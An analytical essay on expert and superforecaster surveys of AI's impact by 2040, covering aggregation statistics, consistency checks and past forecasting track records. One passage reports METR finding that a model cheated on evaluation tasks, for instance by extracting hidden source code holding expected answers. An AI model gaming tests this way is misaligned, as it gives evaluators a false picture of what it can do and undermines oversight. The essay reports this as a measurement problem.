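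The Institute's summary gives no margins of error for these changes, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 were experts, because the panel had only 60 superforecasters. The margin of error is then about 0.12 levels for the experts' average change and at least 0.23 for the superforecasters'. Both groups' averages rose by more than chance would usually produce.

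Revisions of more than one level nearly canceled out, because the share of people who rose by that much was only 4 percentage points larger than the share who fell by that much. If each of these people moved by 1.5 levels, the difference added only 0.06 levels to the average. The rest of the increase must have come from smaller revisions, unless the people who rose sharply moved much farther than those who fell sharply.

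The level each person considered most likely changed more visibly. Among experts who answered twice, the share who put their highest probability on Level 8 grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was Level 7 in 2025 (38%) and Level 8 in 2026 (43%).

Such counts can exaggerate small revisions. A panelist who changes from 36% on Level 7 and 34% on Level 8 to the reverse has shifted only two percentage points, but she now counts as a Level 8 forecaster. The counts also miss some large revisions. They stay the same when an expert raises Level 10 from 2% to 20% but still considers Level 8 most likely.

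An average level has a different weakness, because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Any of these shifts would raise a panelist's average by about 0.20:

- 20 points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8;
- 10 points from Level 7 to Level 9;
- 7 points from Level 7 to Level 10.

A government preparing for upheaval would care much more about the last shift than the first. If each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 multiplies the typical impact by about 1.6. If the levels only rank technologies by impact, the rise doesn't correspond to any definite change in impact.

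The Institute could avoid both problems by publishing the probability of Level 8 or above for repeat respondents only. Calculating that probability requires no assumption about the distance between levels.

### Averages, medians and a forecast that nobody holds

LEAP reports medians for most of its questions. A median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, so a few extreme ones barely affect it. Murphy and colleagues used averages for the impact question because medians for several categories need not add up to 100%. Three panelists are enough to show the problem:

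| | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second panelist | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Third panelist | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 33% | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Averages add up correctly, but a few people can shift them a lot. The experts' average of 11% for Level 10, an impact like the rise of humans, could mean that nearly all of them gave it about 11%, or that nine out of ten gave it 2% and the tenth gave it 92%. An official who reads only the average can't tell whether the worry is widely shared or strongly held by a small minority.

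Answers to LEAP's question about AI progress by 2030 suggest the truth is somewhere in between. The experts gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 23% and a median of 20%. Half of them answered between 10% and 30%, and the highest tenth answered 50% or more. High answers from a minority therefore raised the average by only a few points. Opinions about Level 10 may be more lopsided, because it is a more extreme outcome.

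The mode is the most common answer or, in one person's distribution, the most likely level. Murphy and colleagues write in one place that the median expert predicts an impact like electricity's and in another that experts "modally expect" it. Both descriptions fit the averages for 2025. Level 8 had the highest average probability and also contained the median, since 37% of the probability was below Level 8 and 68% was at or below it. But among the experts who later answered again, only 38% had considered Level 8 the most likely outcome, so most of them had not favored the level that led on average.

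Averaging can even produce a forecast that nobody on the panel holds. Suppose half the panel gives 60%, 30% and 10% to Levels 7, 8 and 9, and the other half gives 10%, 30% and 60%. The average is 35%, 30% and 35%, which makes Level 8 the least likely outcome, although every panelist ranked it second. A reader might wrongly conclude that the experts expect AI's impact to be either modest or enormous and consider the middle unlikely.

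An average can also be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose one panelist studies AI research and another studies how firms adopt AI. Both start from a 50% chance of some event, and each correctly raises it to 70% after seeing her own evidence. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the two odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%, while the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

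Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, citing a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts gives a badly calibrated one. The correction for LEAP would probably be smaller than in the example, because its panelists read many of the same papers and use the same AI models. Calculating the correction for the impact question would also require knowing how much of the panelists' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from a list of percentages.

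### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A wide average distribution can arise because each person is unsure or because people disagree. Statisticians separate the two using variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

In the example of the divided panel, the half that leans toward Level 7 averages 7.5, and the other half averages 8.5. Each panelist's own distribution has a variance of 0.45. Each group's average is half a level from the panel's average of 8.0, so the variance between panelists is 0.5², or 0.25. The total variance is 0.45 + 0.25, or 0.70, and disagreement accounts for 36% of it.

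Very different panels can produce the same average of 35%, 30% and 35%:

| Panel | Variance within people | Variance between people | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 35%, 30% and 35% | 0.70 | 0 | 0% |
| Half answer 60%, 30% and 10%; half answer 10%, 30% and 60% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 35% of people are certain of Level 7, 30% of Level 8 and 35% of Level 9 | 0 | 0.70 | 100% |

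An official consulting the panel in the first row would gain nothing by asking another member, since they all give the same forecast. She would have to prepare for several outcomes or wait for new evidence. Every member of the panel in the last row is certain, but most must be wrong, so she should ask what each group knows that the others don't.

Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among experts, across all LEAP questions on which panelists could express uncertainty. Using questions for which panelists gave three quantiles, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, combined the curves into one distribution and split its variance.

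The overall split is even, but it varies by question. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the combined distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. Experts were less sure about later years, but the differences between their central estimates grew even faster than their uncertainty. For sales of AI-discovered drugs, the share due to experts' own uncertainty rose from 41% for 2030 to 48% for 2040.

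These percentages depend partly on how the researchers extended the curves below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where panelists gave no answers. Variance is particularly sensitive to the extremes because it squares distances from the mean. Longer tails would make each panelist look less certain and reduce the share due to disagreement, even with the same answers.

Members of the public appeared more certain than experts relative to how much they disagreed, since their own uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation. They may really hold more diverse views than experts. But misread questions and carelessly typed numbers also add to the variation between people, so part of the difference may be error.

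Murphy and colleagues' results for the impact question include no such split. The Institute could calculate one without fitting curves, since every panelist gives a probability for each level. The published averages are enough to estimate the total variance. If the experts' 30% for Levels 5 to 7 in 2026 consisted of 2%, 6% and 22%, their average level would be 8.06, the same as the repeat respondents' average, and the total variance would be about 1.3.

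We don't know how much the experts' individual average levels differ. If those averages had a standard deviation of 0.8, disagreement would account for about half the variance, as on LEAP's other questions. If the standard deviation were 0.5, disagreement would account for only about a fifth. Some of that disagreement would be about what the levels mean, since panelists disagree even about AI's present level.

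### AGI by 2040

Nobody will settle the impact question, but we can compare the answers with the panel's other forecasts. Experts gave Levels 9 and 10 together a 35% chance, which looks high compared with their AGI forecast. The median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 22% by 2040 if the chance rises steadily from 2039 to 2050.

The 13-point gap could come entirely from comparing an average with a median. Suppose five panelists put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 22%, 58% and 80%, and each gives the same probability to Levels 9 and 10 combined. Their average on the impact question is 35% and their median for AGI is 22%, a gap of 13 points even though each panelist gave the same answer to both questions.

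It is also possible for one person to hold both views. If she gives AGI a 22% chance and Level 9 or above a 35% chance, what she thinks AGI would do determines what she must think about a world without it:

| Chance of Level 9 or above if AGI arrives by 2040 | Chance of Level 9 or above if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 35% | 35% |

The first row is easy to defend because LEAP defines AGI so strictly that an AI that transformed science and manufacturing but did legal work poorly would not qualify. The last row is much harder to defend because it implies that AGI does not change the chance of a huge impact.

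The two forecasts are therefore compatible, although some panelists may have given incompatible answers. The Institute asked both questions in the same survey, so it could count how many people gave Level 10 a higher probability than AGI. Even those answers would not necessarily be contradictory, because the AGI question is about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be years after it first does.

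### A conflict over software tasks

The experts' forecasts about software tasks are harder to reconcile. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success when the 2026 survey opened in April. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert didn't expect AI to reach 8 hours until 2030. Even if that meant the end of 2030, the length would have to double only about every three years after 2026.

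Many experts probably continued the recent trend for the nearer date and relied on a general sense of caution for the later one, though some may have expected progress to slow sharply as soon as 2026 ends. The superforecasters were more consistent. Their medians of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028 imply doubling at least every 20 months, which is a milder slowdown.

This conflict weakens the experts' forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities more than it weakens their impact forecasts. But it suggests that a panel can give sensible answers to two questions about the same quantity without checking what happens in between.

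### Catastrophes and the highest level

If Level 10 includes AI replacing humans as the dominant species, as Silver's example does, an 11% chance of Level 10 by 2040 might seem to require a similarly high chance of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, experts gave much lower figures for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

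| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To compare these with Level 10, we need one figure that covers every speed of progress. In 2025, the experts put 28% on slow progress and 23% on rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. If the risk under moderate progress is somewhere between the other two, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is about 2% to 4%. This estimate is rough because the scenario figures are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities.

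Applying Silver's even odds of a good or bad outcome at Level 10 to the experts' 11% gives a 5.5% chance of a bad outcome by 2040. The low catastrophe figures don't contradict the 11%. The experts may be more optimistic than Silver about Level 10, or they may imagine bad outcomes without mass death, such as people losing control of their governments to AI. The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. An AI-caused decline that killed 12% of humanity evenly over 15 years would kill only about 4% in any five-year period, below the 10% threshold.

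The catastrophe forecasts are also roughly consistent with each other. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance by 2100 to a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and 10% to one caused by AI. That leaves about 5% for pandemics, nuclear wars and other disasters in which AI plays no direct part. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. A 2% risk from AI then implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. So the experts seem to think rapid AI progress adds a new danger without changing the others much. The subtraction mixes medians from different people, so the close match may be partly luck.

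The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe about fivefold. That fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the forecasts for 2030 rise more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. People may find it hard to choose between such small percentages, as respondents to the Institute's extinction survey did.

### Growth without an explosion

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tenth survey, from June and July 2026, the median expert predicted that they would grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At that rate an economy doubles in 14 years instead of 35. The prediction for emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, was close to 6%.

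These numbers look small beside Level 9 if we treat farming and industry as changes in the rate of economic growth. The economy grew roughly 45 times as fast under industry as under farming, while 5% is only two and a half times as fast as 2%. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, even with rapid progress, growth in advanced economies would reach 10% or more in 2050. The chance is presumably lower with slower progress, so if Level 9 required such growth, its overall probability should be below 10%. Yet experts gave Levels 9 and 10 together a 35% chance for 2040.

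The forecasts conflict only if Level 9 requires explosive economic growth. LEAP lists the Industrial Revolution at Level 9, and British output grew by only about 2% a year during the nineteenth century, so 5% is very fast by comparison. Most of the experts who gave Level 9 a high probability must have been thinking of changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution that don't require explosive growth.

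Some of those changes might be political. In its ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight that are now democracies would become authoritarian, as China and Russia already are. Such a change could alter the course of history without showing up in growth statistics.

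Forecasts of AI's dollar value to users seem to point to a lower level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much the average American chatbot user would demand to give up AI for a month. Experts estimated about $450 for 2026, or $5,400 a year. In experiments from 2019, the equivalent annual amounts were $3,648 for digital maps, $8,414 for email and $17,530 for search engines. If progress is rapid, experts expected the amount for AI to reach about $18,000 a year by 2030, close to the figure for search engines.

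The comparison with search is weak evidence about AI's impact on society by 2040, because the payment measures only what users would lose by giving up AI themselves. A patient whose doctor found her treatment with AI might never have opened a chatbot, and she would keep the benefit if she gave up her access. The Institute also warns that the 2019 experiments used different methods. Silver puts the internet at Level 8, and search is only one part of it, but valuing AI about as much as search doesn't conflict with placing AI at the higher levels.

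### Longer lives but no happier ones

The panel forecast large but not revolutionary gains in health. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments alone would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

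American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79. The median expert expects it to rise over the next 77 years by another 6 years if AI progress is slow and by 16 if it is rapid. The rapid forecast is only slightly better than the gain since 1946, although that scenario includes personalized cancer cures by 2030.

An expert can reasonably believe that AI will transform research, work and politics while human bodies remain hard to repair. Curing cancer would add only a few years to life expectancy, because many of the people saved would soon die of something else. Getting far beyond 95 would probably require slowing aging itself. But someone who gives Level 10 a high probability because she expects AI to solve nearly every scientific problem should expect life expectancy to rise by more than 16 years by 2100.

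Forecasters expect average life satisfaction to change little. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the world average in 2025 was 5.44. Across most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for 2040 is about 5.5 or 5.6. Ratings have barely responded to other large events, including the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, so a forecast of stable ratings doesn't imply that little will happen.

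This is consistent with a high level of impact if the panelist read "net impact" as the size of the change. She can then expect a world as different from today's as farming villages were from hunting camps, with people no more satisfied than before. If she instead subtracted harms from benefits, she needs to explain which benefits would be large enough for Level 9 but barely change how people judge their own lives.

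### The public's fast progress and small impact

The differences between groups also seem contradictory. In 2025, members of the public gave an average probability of 26% to rapid AI progress by 2030, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. On the impact question, however, Murphy and colleagues found that the public gave the lowest probability to Level 8 or above, at 43%, while experts gave 63% and superforecasters were in between.

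People can expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will change society much, but it would be strange if many members of the public did, because the rapid scenario includes AI that can run companies and robots that can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. Their predictions about how other panelists would vote may also have had little to do with their own views of AI. So the public's results are a weaker guide than the experts' to how capability and impact are connected.

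A smaller share of the public than of experts expected AI to be good for the United States. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, the public also gave a lower probability to a serious AI accident or attack by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Someone can consistently hold both views if she expects AI to do less overall, bringing fewer disasters as well as fewer benefits, especially if her main worry is that people will become worse at making decisions and forming relationships.

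## Judging forecasts that cannot be settled

A panel's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Forecasts are usually checked against the outcome, but nobody will rule on AI's level in 2040. Even a ruling would reveal little about which forecast was better, and it could not show that any one probability was right. The experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance in 2026, the superforecasters gave it 34%, and the public gave it 21% in 2025. If a jury of historians decided in 2041 that AI had reached Level 8, that verdict would be only 1.03 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', and 1.7 times as likely as under the public's.

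When a forecast cannot be settled, researchers can examine how well people predicted the effects of earlier technologies and how well today's panelists predict the outcomes of AI questions that do get settled.

### Earlier forecasts of a technology's effects

In the early 1960s NASA paid for a study of what space travel might do to society. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the resulting book, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), in which historians and economists, including Fogel, examined the American railroads as a possible guide. Mazlish concluded that an invention helps some regions and trades and harms others, that its effects change as it develops, and that no single invention determines the course of an economy.

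These lessons have held up, but they would have held up for almost any technology. They contain no size, date or probability, so they cannot be scored sixty years later. A reader who took the analogy literally would have expected spaceflight to matter by carrying people and freight, but it has mattered mostly through satellites that send information, such as positions, weather pictures and television.

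Forecasts of the internet are easier to check because more people wrote them down. Elon University collected more than 4,000 predictions made between 1990 and 1995. In 2004 it worked with the Pew Internet & American Life Project on the survey of 1,286 experts that included ratings of institutional change from 1 to 10. The experts expected the internet to change news and publishing the most and religion the least. The forecast for news and publishing looks accurate, since American newspapers lost more than half their advertising revenue over the next decade. But nobody can score the ratings themselves, because no examples defined the points on the scale.

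Two-thirds of the same experts agreed that a devastating attack would hit the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. By 2014 criminals and foreign governments had broken into many American networks, but no attack had blacked out the grid, so whether the experts were wrong depends on whether those break-ins count as "devastating."

Scoring forecasters properly requires judging every item on a complete list of their forecasts. Richard Albright did this in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in their book *The Year 2000* (1967). Slightly fewer than half appeared on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications but below half in every other field. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated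 about those two fields and badly overconfident about the rest. However, Albright judged whether the innovations arrived, which is much easier to forecast than how much they would matter.

Crowds do better than that on questions with clear answers. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead. The analysis does not test whether a crowd can look 15 years ahead and compare a new technology with electricity.

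The best-known forecasts are much worse evidence than these collections. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's." People repeat the line because it was so wrong. If 1,000 commentators each made one prediction and 95% were right, there would still be 50 wrong ones to quote.

An older example shows what selective quotation leaves out. Natural History (2006) looks back at a set of predictions for the twentieth century and singles out George Daniels, a railroad official who doubted that transportation would improve as much as it had in the nineteenth. In the article where he expressed that doubt, Daniels also foresaw affordable tourism around the world. Most of the other contributors expected great things of electricity and the automobile, but hardly anyone quotes them because their predictions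 are less entertaining. The collection also included a map of a future American Federation that covered most of the Western Hemisphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the southern half of Australia, an error in the opposite direction that never became famous. Anyone who wants to argue that experts underestimate technology, or that they overestimate it, can find many quotations in support.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

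The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids this problem because the Forecasting Research Institute fixed the questions in 2022 and later scored everybody's answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
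|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would give the chance of all four happening, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. But the results were closely related. Someone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would learn to reason would have missed all four. With the strongest possible link between the results, the chance of all four would equal the lowest probability given to any one of them, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. So the superforecasters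 did worse on AI, but the evidence is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This may be partly because of the questions about green technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

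The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, but were closer to the truth only in AI. AI experts may have known something about AI that superforecasters didn't, or specialists may simply be optimistic about the technologies they work on, and AI happened to progress quickly. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts of AI's impact, because LEAP's experts also give somewhat higher forecasts there than its superforecasters.

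Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

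One reason for holding such a tournament was to find out whose judgment about the distant future deserves trust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments on existential risk, called for holding forecasters rigorously accountable for short-term accuracy, even though the main subject was threats to the human species. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Track records so far give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI or the experts' higher one.

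More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. As with LEAP's questions about what its panel will say, forecasters have to predict what the judge will say as well as how the technology will develop.

### LEAP's first misses

LEAP is younger, and few of its forecasts have come due. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few months, before the Forecasting Research Institute had published these forecasts.

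The miss was real but is based on very few problems. As a reader pointed out under the Institute's post, the hard section had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the Institute asked the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. A lucky result becomes more likely because several companies submit models and only the best score counts.

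By May 8, AI had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's measure of software task length, just short of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. The experts' median could be right only if that figure grew by less than 10% in the nearly eight months left. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the task length had been doubling every four months, and METR found in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. If the task length kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of 2026. It would pass 8 hours two years before the superforecasters' median date and four years before the experts'.

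The exact size of the error may be hard to establish, even for a quantity that sounds definite. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited flaws in a test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of a given length, completes 14 honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 85% if cheating counts as success, 70% if it counts as failure, and 82% if the evaluator excludes those three runs. The model is therefore above the 80% line unless cheating counts as failure.

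METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or not at all. A forecaster who was right about the AI systems in 2026 could therefore be marked wrong because METR never tested the best one. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

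LEAP's question about when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own forecasting test, involves an even more awkward comparison. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Institute's short summary of the superforecasters' answers left out important nuance. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the Institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done since. It planned a new round with them for the fall of 2026.

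### From benchmarks to society

The misses on AI capabilities mostly point the same way, so it is tempting to conclude that the panel is underestimating AI's impact too. One survey allows a direct test, because the same people forecast both capabilities and a few of their effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who made predictions about 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
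|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
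| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but were badly wrong on the last two rows, in opposite directions. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and roughly three times as much public concern as there was. Forecasting capabilities well did not keep them from misjudging what would happen outside the laboratory.

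The group differed from LEAP's panel. The AI Digest recruited its members largely through social media and a newsletter, most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030. Members who expected such machines later were just as accurate, although a year of fast progress should favor people who expect them sooner. This again suggests that short-run scores are a poor way to choose between long-run views.

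Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's outdated baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the correct year-end total of about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct baseline, Epoch AI calculates that people who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue is a closer measure of impact than a test score because it reflects what customers will pay for. But the revenue is still small on the scale of the impact question, at about a tenth of one percent of the American economy.

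How far a surprise about capabilities should change a forecast of impact depends on what the forecaster believes about the step between them. Suppose a panelist gives some probability to AI being able to do most scientific research by 2035. If that probability changes and her other beliefs don't, then:

change in impact forecast = change in capability forecast × (chance of Level 9 or above with the capability − chance without it)

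Two panelists each start with a 25% chance of such AI and a 32.5% chance of Level 9 or above by 2040. After seeing the benchmark results, both raise their estimate for such AI to 50%.

| | Level 9 or above if AI can do most research | Level 9 or above if it can't | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 70% | 20% | 32.5% | 45% |
| Second panelist | 40% | 30% | 32.5% | 35% |

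The second panelist thinks organizations and laws will determine how quickly AI affects society, whatever AI can do. She takes the benchmarks into account, but the news barely changes her forecast.

The first panelist might also have reason to revise her forecast by less than 12.5 points. If AI's abilities have exceeded her expectations while its effects have only matched them, each gain in ability has produced less change than she expected. Suppose she therefore lowers the 70% to 50%. Her forecast is then 35% (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20%), almost the same as before the surprise, so someone who saw only her two impact forecasts would think she had learned nothing.

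Recent evidence gives some support to that kind of discount. In January, a lead researcher on time horizons explained for METR (2026) that the measure is roughly the amount of human labor an AI can replace on test tasks, not the length of time it can work independently. Many real jobs lack the clear goals and automatic checks of such tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

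The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it succeeding at much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Some of that gap could arise because employees who come to trust an AI system give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. Still, OpenAI and Google are two of the companies with the most experience of AI, so they should be among the first places where benchmark gains turn into useful work.

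Capability is still necessary for a large impact, though not sufficient. No amount of adoption could have given the AI systems of 2020 an impact like agriculture's. A capability that arrives early also leaves people more time to adopt it before the deadline. Experts expected a 33% score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2030, ten years before the impact question closes. AI systems reached it about five years sooner, so companies have about 15 years instead of ten to use programming tools of that quality.

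The extra years count only if programming skill was what held companies back. If they were waiting for reliable systems, new laws or managers willing to reorganize, an early benchmark score does not bring adoption forward. Adoption can also fall short of forecasts, as it did in the tournament for hydrogen and carbon capture, green technologies that have to be built and paid for at scale. The benchmark misses are therefore a reason to raise a forecast of AI's impact somewhat, but each forecaster has to justify the amount with beliefs about diffusion.

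### Checks that researchers could run

Historians could help by rating past technologies as they stood 15 years after their introduction and again after 50. For electric power, counted from Edison's station in 1882, that means 1897 and 1932. To avoid choosing only technologies that succeeded, researchers should draw them from lists made at the time. The exhibits at the 1939 New York World's Fair, for example, included television and nylon, but also Elektro, a walking robot.

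Suppose the technologies that reached Level 8 after 50 years averaged only 6.8 after 15. The LEAP experts' average of 8.06 for AI in 2040, 18 years after ChatGPT, would imply that AI will develop far faster than its predecessors. Some panelists may believe that, but others might realize they had been comparing AI early in its development with electricity after it had matured. Silver's ratings and Zvi's reader polls come closest to such an exercise, but neither rates technologies at a fixed age or uses a panel of historians.

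The ratings would also show how much of the panel's disagreement is about AI. If the ratings of historians, who know how events turned out, have a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, and the panelists' AI forecasts have one of 0.8, differences in how panelists read the scale could account for most of the variance in their forecasts (0.49 out of 0.64).

Better still, the panelists could themselves rate the old technologies. Political scientists led by Gary King published a method of this kind in 2004. Chinese survey respondents had reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. King and his colleagues also asked both groups to rate the same fictional people, and the Chinese respondents applied a much lower standard. Correcting for this difference reversed the order. A LEAP panelist who places the VCR at Level 8 is probably using a generous scale for AI as well, and researchers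 could adjust her forecast accordingly.

LEAP could add one question a year asking panelists to rate AI's present level. Panelists could also predict the next year's average rating, which would make part of an unanswerable question resolvable within twelve months. So far the Institute has asked only about 2040, and it knows panelists' views of the present only from remarks in their rationales. With this method, however, panelists would be judging their own forecasts, and if everyone gets used to AI, the ratings could stay flat while society changes. A separate group of raters who make no forecasts, such as historians and labor economists, would reduce that risk.

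Researchers could also attach measurable signs to each level and test them on technologies whose level is not in much dispute:

| Level | A possible sign for AI by 2040 | Trying the sign on older technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Most adults use it every week | Social media passes, but so does the microwave oven, which Silver puts at Level 6 |
| 8 | Most employers have reorganized their work around it | Electricity passes; the automobile changed towns more than workplaces |
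| 9 | The world economy doubles in half the usual time | The Industrial Revolution passes; nuclear weapons fail |
| 10 | AI makes most important decisions without people | Nothing since the rise of humans can serve as a test |

Each sign either puts something at the wrong level or can't be tested, so each level would need several signs. LEAP's questions already cover much of what is needed, including work hours, electricity, drug sales and employment, but LEAP has not linked these quantities to the levels. The Institute could do this by asking panelists for the probability of Level 8 or above if AI assists with 30% of American work hours in 2030, and again if it assists with less than 10%. It used a similar approach to look for cruxes in the dispute over catastrophe.

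Conditional questions like these are harder than ordinary ones, at least for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. For both human and AI forecasters, the Institute should write down a substitute for each sign in advance, in case the sign becomes unusable. For example, the 421 forecasters for 2025 had to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's risk from persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, and the question was never resolved.
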